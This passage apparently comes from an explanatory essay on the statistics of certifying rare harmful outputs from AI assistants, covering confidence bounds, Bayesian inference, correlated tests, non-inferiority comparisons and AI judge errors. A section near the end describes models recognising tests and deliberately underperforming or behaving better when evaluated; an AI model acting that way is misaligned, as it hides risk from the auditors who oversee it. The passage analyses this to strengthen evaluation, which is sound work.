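An upper bound at or below the limit confirms R2, and a lower bound above the limit refutes it. In a test of 29,956 requests, no failures would confirm R2 and seven or more would refute it. With one to six failures, the limit lies between the two bounds, and the auditor can neither confirm nor refute R2. A company that hasn't confirmed R2 may therefore still meet it.

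The bounds also depend on what the tester counts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) discusses a result from Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model, in which 4 of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. A two-sided 95% interval, with 2.5% on each side, runs from 0.33% to 3.09% of prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. A requirement such as R2 needs the rate per response, because users receive individual responses.

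### One in a billion

By the rule of three, confirming a limit of 1 failure in a billion hours takes about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer whose allowed probability of failure on a ten-hour flight is 1 in a billion. Testers would expect to wait about 10 billion hours for a single failure, and one failure would still be too few for a reliable estimate.

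| Copies running at once | Expected wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Testing can still take too long if programmers fix each bug as it appears and project the improvement forward. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability fell from 98% per input to less than 0.1% as programmers removed bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required level once 23 bugs had been removed, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

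Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also considered mathematical models of a system's structure and arguments from good engineering practice. They concluded that combining these with testing lets engineers demonstrate higher reliability, but not nearly enough to solve the problem. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level, while recognising that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate extreme reliability.

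The largest AI developers can accumulate trials much faster than the aircraft makers of the 1990s could. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models receive billions of queries a day, so 3 billion requests may be only a few days' traffic. The number of trials is then no longer the main obstacle. Someone would still have to determine whether each request led to serious harm, and by then any harm would already have reached users. The company in our example, however, would need about 250,000 years of requests to confirm twelve nines.

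### How much a clean benchmark should change your mind

A 95% confidence level does not mean that an assistant that passes has a 95% chance of meeting R2. To find out how far a result should move someone's opinion, Kaur uses a likelihood ratio, which divides the probability of the result if the risk is high by its probability if the risk is acceptable. Kaur mostly takes "acceptable" to mean half the high rate p. For a clean run:

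likelihood ratio = ((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))ⁿ

The new odds of high risk are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, shows how quickly the evidence weakens as harm becomes rarer.

| High rate | Likelihood ratio after 520 clean prompts | Odds of high risk fall by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.07 | 14 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.77 | 1.3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.97 | 1.03 |

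R2's 29,956 clean trials are 0.22 times as likely if the risk is 1 in 10,000 as if it is 1 in 20,000. An auditor who began with even odds between those two risks would, after the clean run, put the chance of the higher one at 18%.

Solving for p gives the rarest harm about which a clean run can be informative. Let N be the most trials the tester can afford, r the acceptable rate divided by the high one, and τ (tau) the likelihood ratio the tester wants:

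smallest useful p ≈ −ln τ / (N × (1 − r))

With 100,000 trials, and r and τ both at 0.5, the boundary is about 1.4 in 100,000. For rarer harms, even 100,000 trials without the harm occurring would not halve the odds of high risk. Kaur argues that developers should stop building larger benchmarks for such harms and rely on other evidence. The formula is useful because a team can apply it before paying for the test. However, 100,000 is only Kaur's assumption about what is feasible. R2 lies on the testable side of the boundary.

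Kaur also claims that a clean run can be stronger evidence than one harmful output. This is true, but less surprising than it sounds, because both results are evidence of the lower risk. In 520 prompts, we would expect about five harmful outputs at the high rate of 1 in 100 and two or three at the acceptable rate, so seeing only one is more likely at the acceptable rate.

Kaur then compared eight test suites with these standards. Kaur used only the suites' sizes and assumed the harm rates, so the comparison doesn't rank their quality. One of the suites actually measures whether models refuse harmless requests.

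- **Bounding one model's risk.** At a harm rate of 1 in 100, the usual 5% standard takes 299 clean prompts, and seven of the eight suites have that many. At 1 in 1,000 it takes about 3,000, and the largest suite has 2,100. A model with that rate would get through AdvBench without a failure 59% of the time.
- **Comparing two models.** If one model does harm at a rate of 1 in 100 and another at half that rate, the suites would detect the difference between 15% and 59% of the time. An 80% chance takes about 3,679 prompts for each model.

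Kaur sets two conditions for a useful evaluation besides sample size: the test inputs must represent real use, and good results must carry over to new wordings and new kinds of attack. If either condition isn't met, even a million prompts can produce a very tight bound on the wrong quantity.

Skilled attackers may provide more evidence than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose a testing team would break an unsafe model in 90% of its campaigns and an acceptable one in 10%. One failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine, as much as about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. If the team would break the acceptable model 90% of the time too, a failed campaign would not change the odds. These percentages are Kaur's illustrations. To measure the rate for unsafe models, a developer needs a positive control, a model that testers already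 know to be unsafe. A campaign counts as one trial even if it includes a hundred attempts, since the attacker learns from each attempt.

### What prior evidence buys

An auditor may know a good deal about an assistant before testing it, for example from its design or from similar systems. In Bayesian inference, the auditor expresses this knowledge as a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. This gives a conclusion such as "a 95% probability that the risk is at most 1 in 10,000", which is how people often misread a confidence level. But few auditors can honestly give a probability for every possible failure rate.

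Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The auditor states only what the evidence supports, and the method finds the prior that fits those statements and gives the least favourable answer. Suppose the auditor's confidence is θ that the failure rate is no higher than a goal g, which is stricter than the limit b. In the worst case, every good assistant is exactly at g, where a clean run is least likely, and every other assistant is just above b, where a bad one is most likely to have a clean run. After n clean trials, the auditor's confidence that the assistant meets the limit is

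θ(1 − g)ⁿ / [θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

For R2, with a goal of 1 in 100,000:

| Confidence in the goal before testing | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence in R2 |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 57,100 |
| 50% | about 32,700 |
| 75% | about 20,500 |
| 90% | about 8,300 |

Good prior evidence can replace thousands of trials. It needs as much scrutiny as the tests do, because an auditor who trusts a design too readily will stop testing too soon.

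### When clean runs stop helping

All these calculations assume independent trials, but test writers often produce many prompts from one template. Kaur uses a standard correction for this, which divides the number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of prompts in a family and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results within it. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 29,956 prompts are worth only about 15,800 independent ones. The correction is approximate, but the direction is right for any positive correlation.

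*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model in which one test result can affect the next. If the results are perfectly correlated, a system either passes every test or fails every test, so tests after the first add no information. A system with a failure probability just above 1 in 10,000 then has almost a 99.99% chance of passing every test, whether there are ten tests or ten million.

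Positive correlation between test results matters even if an auditor only suspects it. Suppose the auditor who starts with 75% confidence in the goal also has a 5% suspicion that the results are positively correlated. The conservative method assigns that 5% to the worst case, in which the tests are perfectly correlated and the assistant is just above the limit.

| Clean trials | Confidence in R2 if trials are certainly independent | Confidence with a 5% suspicion of correlation |
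|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 20,500 | 95% | 89% |
| 35,000 | 99% | 90% |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | 85% |
| 300,000 | almost 100% | 43% |

If the auditor has this suspicion, confidence never reaches 95%, and after about 35,000 trials each further success lowers it. This is reasonable because an assistant that fails at the goal rate of 1 in 100,000 should fail about three times in 300,000 trials. If it never fails, the auditor should start to wonder whether the tests are too easy or the checker is missing failures, as Salako and Zhao suggest.

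In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Salako and Zhao show that a few failures can sometimes leave an auditor more confident than no failures would. They also describe an exception for systems simple enough to have no faults, such as some nuclear protection systems. A perfect system would pass every test, so a long run without failures is no longer suspicious. But if the auditor is 70% confident that the system is perfect and has the same 5% suspicion, the auditor's confidence still levels off at about 93%. Hardly anyone could justify high confidence that a language model is perfect.

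If a system passes every test and an auditor doubts the result, the auditor can run the same tests on a positive control that fails at a known rate. If the control also passes everything, the problem is in the tests.

### Estimates and proven bounds for rare outputs

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can refuse a request once and give a harmful answer the next time. Angell and colleagues gave five small open models 313 harmful requests. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

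Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation. Importance sampling takes less, because researchers sample from a substitute model that produces harmful answers more often and then correct for the difference. If the substitute gives a certain answer 1,000 times as often as the real model, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of an answer. Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 samples from the real model would usually include no harmful answer.

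An estimate of this kind is right on average, but any single estimate may be too low, especially if the substitute rarely produces some kind of harm that the real model produces. Such an estimate can't confirm R2 without an upper bound.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) computes lower bounds on the probability of harm that need no confidence level. A language model assigns an exact probability to every answer it can give, so if a search finds several different harmful answers, the total probability of harm must be at least the sum of their probabilities. For one request to a small model, this method proved a risk of at least 6 in 10 million. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful answer and gave an upper bound of about 5%. The true risk could be anywhere between these two bounds, which differ by a factor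 of more than 80,000.

| Type of result | What it can do for a limit of 1 in 10,000 | Reported example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | suggest which side the risk is on | around 1 in 10,000, from 500 samples (Angell and colleagues) |
| Upper bound | confirm the limit, if the bound is no higher | 1 in 174, after 520 clean prompts (Kaur) |
| Lower bound | refute the limit, if the bound is higher | 6 in 10 million (Nazeri and colleagues) |

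The lower bound in the table would refute a claim that harm is impossible, but it is far too low to refute a limit of 1 in 10,000. Both 2026 methods need access to the model's internal workings, which outside auditors often lack. They also give a figure for one request at a time, while R2 concerns the average over all the requests people send.

### Testing whether the new assistant is riskier

R3 requires version 2.3 to be no riskier than version 1.9. Because every test can miss small increases in risk, the auditor has to allow a small increase, d. Medical researchers use the same approach, called a non-inferiority test, to show that a new drug is not much worse than an old one. The auditor tests both versions, calculates a 95% upper bound on the increase in failure rate from version 1.9 to version 2.3, and accepts version 2.3 if the bound is no higher than d.

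The auditor also wants a good chance of accepting an assistant that deserves it. This chance is the test's power, and 80% is a common choice. If both versions have the same failure rate p, the number of trials for each is approximately

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

where 1.645 comes from the 95% confidence level and 0.842 from the 80% power. With p and d both at 1 in 10,000, n is about 124,000. We would then expect about 12 failures from each version, and the new one would pass if it had no more than about four failures more than the old. With so few failures the formula is rough, and a careful auditor would use an exact method and probably a larger sample.

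| Permitted excess | Trials for each version |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (the risk may double) | about 124,000 |
| 1 in 20,000 (50 percent riskier) | about 495,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 (10 percent riskier) | about 12.4 million |

The last row requires more trials than the company gets requests in a year, so the company could hardly ever show that it had met a rule of "at most 10 percent riskier". Even the easiest row takes four times as many trials as confirming R2 with a run that has no failures, because both failure rates are uncertain.

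The test needs fewer trials if the two versions fail on some of the same requests, or if the new version's risk is actually lower. The rewritten R3 gives both versions the same requests, so any request on which both fail cancels out. If half of each version's failures are on requests where the other also fails, about 62,000 shared requests are enough for the first row. If the new version's risk is half the old one's, the test needs only about 41,000 trials for each version, even if their failures don't overlap.

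A developer should not simply run a small test and report "no significant difference". By Kaur's figures, a comparison using AdvBench would miss a doubling of the harm rate from 0.5% to 1% about 77% of the time. A smaller test is more likely to find no significant difference, so this practice would reward the developer for testing less.

### When use changes

A failure rate is an average over a particular mixture of requests. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a system that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures will measure an accuracy of 94%, while one who reverses the numbers will measure 86%. With the actual proportions of cats and dogs in Germany, the accuracy is 90.7%.

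The same can happen with R2. Suppose the assistant's risk is 5 in 10,000 on medical requests and 0.5 in 10,000 on everything else. If 10% of requests are medical, the average is 0.95 in 10,000 and the assistant meets R2. If the medical share rises to 20%, the average is 1.4 in 10,000 and it no longer does, although nobody has changed the assistant.

Wiesbrock recommends drawing tests in proportion to real use or, if the tests already exist, reweighting the results. To reweight them, the auditor calculates a failure rate for each kind of request, then averages the rates according to each kind's current share of real use. Reweighting works only if the tests include every kind of request that matters. It also changes the margin of error, because a few tests of a rare kind of request may heavily affect the average.

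Public benchmarks don't closely resemble ordinary use. Kaur compared two of them with 9,089 real queries to chatbots and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The prompts may still resemble real attackers' requests, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of such requests to compare them with.

Small changes in wording can also affect the risk of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword harmful requests without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request, the most harmful of 25 rewordings raised the tested model's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about 1 in a million to 19%. The researchers then used 30% of the reworded requests to accurately predict the worst risks among the other 70%. But they split the requests at random, so both groups presumably contained rewordings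 of the same originals, which would make prediction easier than it is for requests on new subjects.

### When the model recognises the test

A model might behave better when it detects a test. Kaur cites research showing that language models can deliberately underperform on evaluations, which could hide a dangerous ability. If a model recognises a share s of the tests and never does harm in those, its failure rate in testing is only (1 − s) times its rate in use. If it recognises 90% of the tests, 29,956 clean trials support a limit of only 1 in 1,000, and the auditor would need ten times as many to support R2. If it recognises all of them, no number of clean trials is enough. This is a practical version of Salako and Zhao's extreme case, because every result depends on the same decision by the model.

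Nobody knows s for a given model, so the correction mainly shows how much s could affect the result. Kaur points out that positive controls help less here, because a control that doesn't recognise tests will make the procedure look more sensitive than it is. The rewritten R2 has a better safeguard. Its auditor samples real requests after the assistant has answered them, so there is no separate test for the model to recognise. But the auditor discovers harm only after it has happened. Before release, the closest substitute is to replay recent real requests under realistic conditions.

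### When the judge is wrong

When there are tens of thousands of answers to check, another AI model often decides which ones count as harmful. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used one to decide whether AI agents had broken rules such as protecting personal data. Angell and colleagues also used AI judges and acknowledge that the judges make mistakes, but did not measure how often. For the 6-in-10-million result, Nazeri and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if it contained any of a few listed words. Their proof is therefore about those words, and some answers containing them may have been harmless.

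When real harm is rare, false alarms can far outnumber the harmful answers that the judge catches. Suppose 1 in 10,000 answers is harmful, and the judge flags 90% of harmful answers and 1 in 1,000 harmless ones. In every 10,000 answers, it will flag about 10.9 on average, of which only 0.9 are harmful. People can fix this fairly easily by reviewing every flagged answer.

Missed harm is harder to find, since nobody reviews the answers that the judge passes. If the judge misses half of all harmful answers, an apparently clean run needs about 59,900 trials to support R2. An auditor can measure the miss rate by mixing known harmful answers into the sample. If the judge catches all 59 of 59 planted answers, the auditor can be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of answers like them. The bounds on the judge and the assistant then both hold with at least 90% confidence. The planted answers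 should include subtle ones, because a test with only obvious ones would overstate how much harm the judge catches.

These problems multiply. Suppose an auditor has 29,956 clean results, but the prompts come in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1, the judge catches 90% of harmful answers, and the model recognises half the tests. The upper bound is then roughly

1 in 10,000 × 1.9 / (0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 4.2 in 10,000

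To bring it back down to R2's limit, the auditor would need about 126,000 clean trials.
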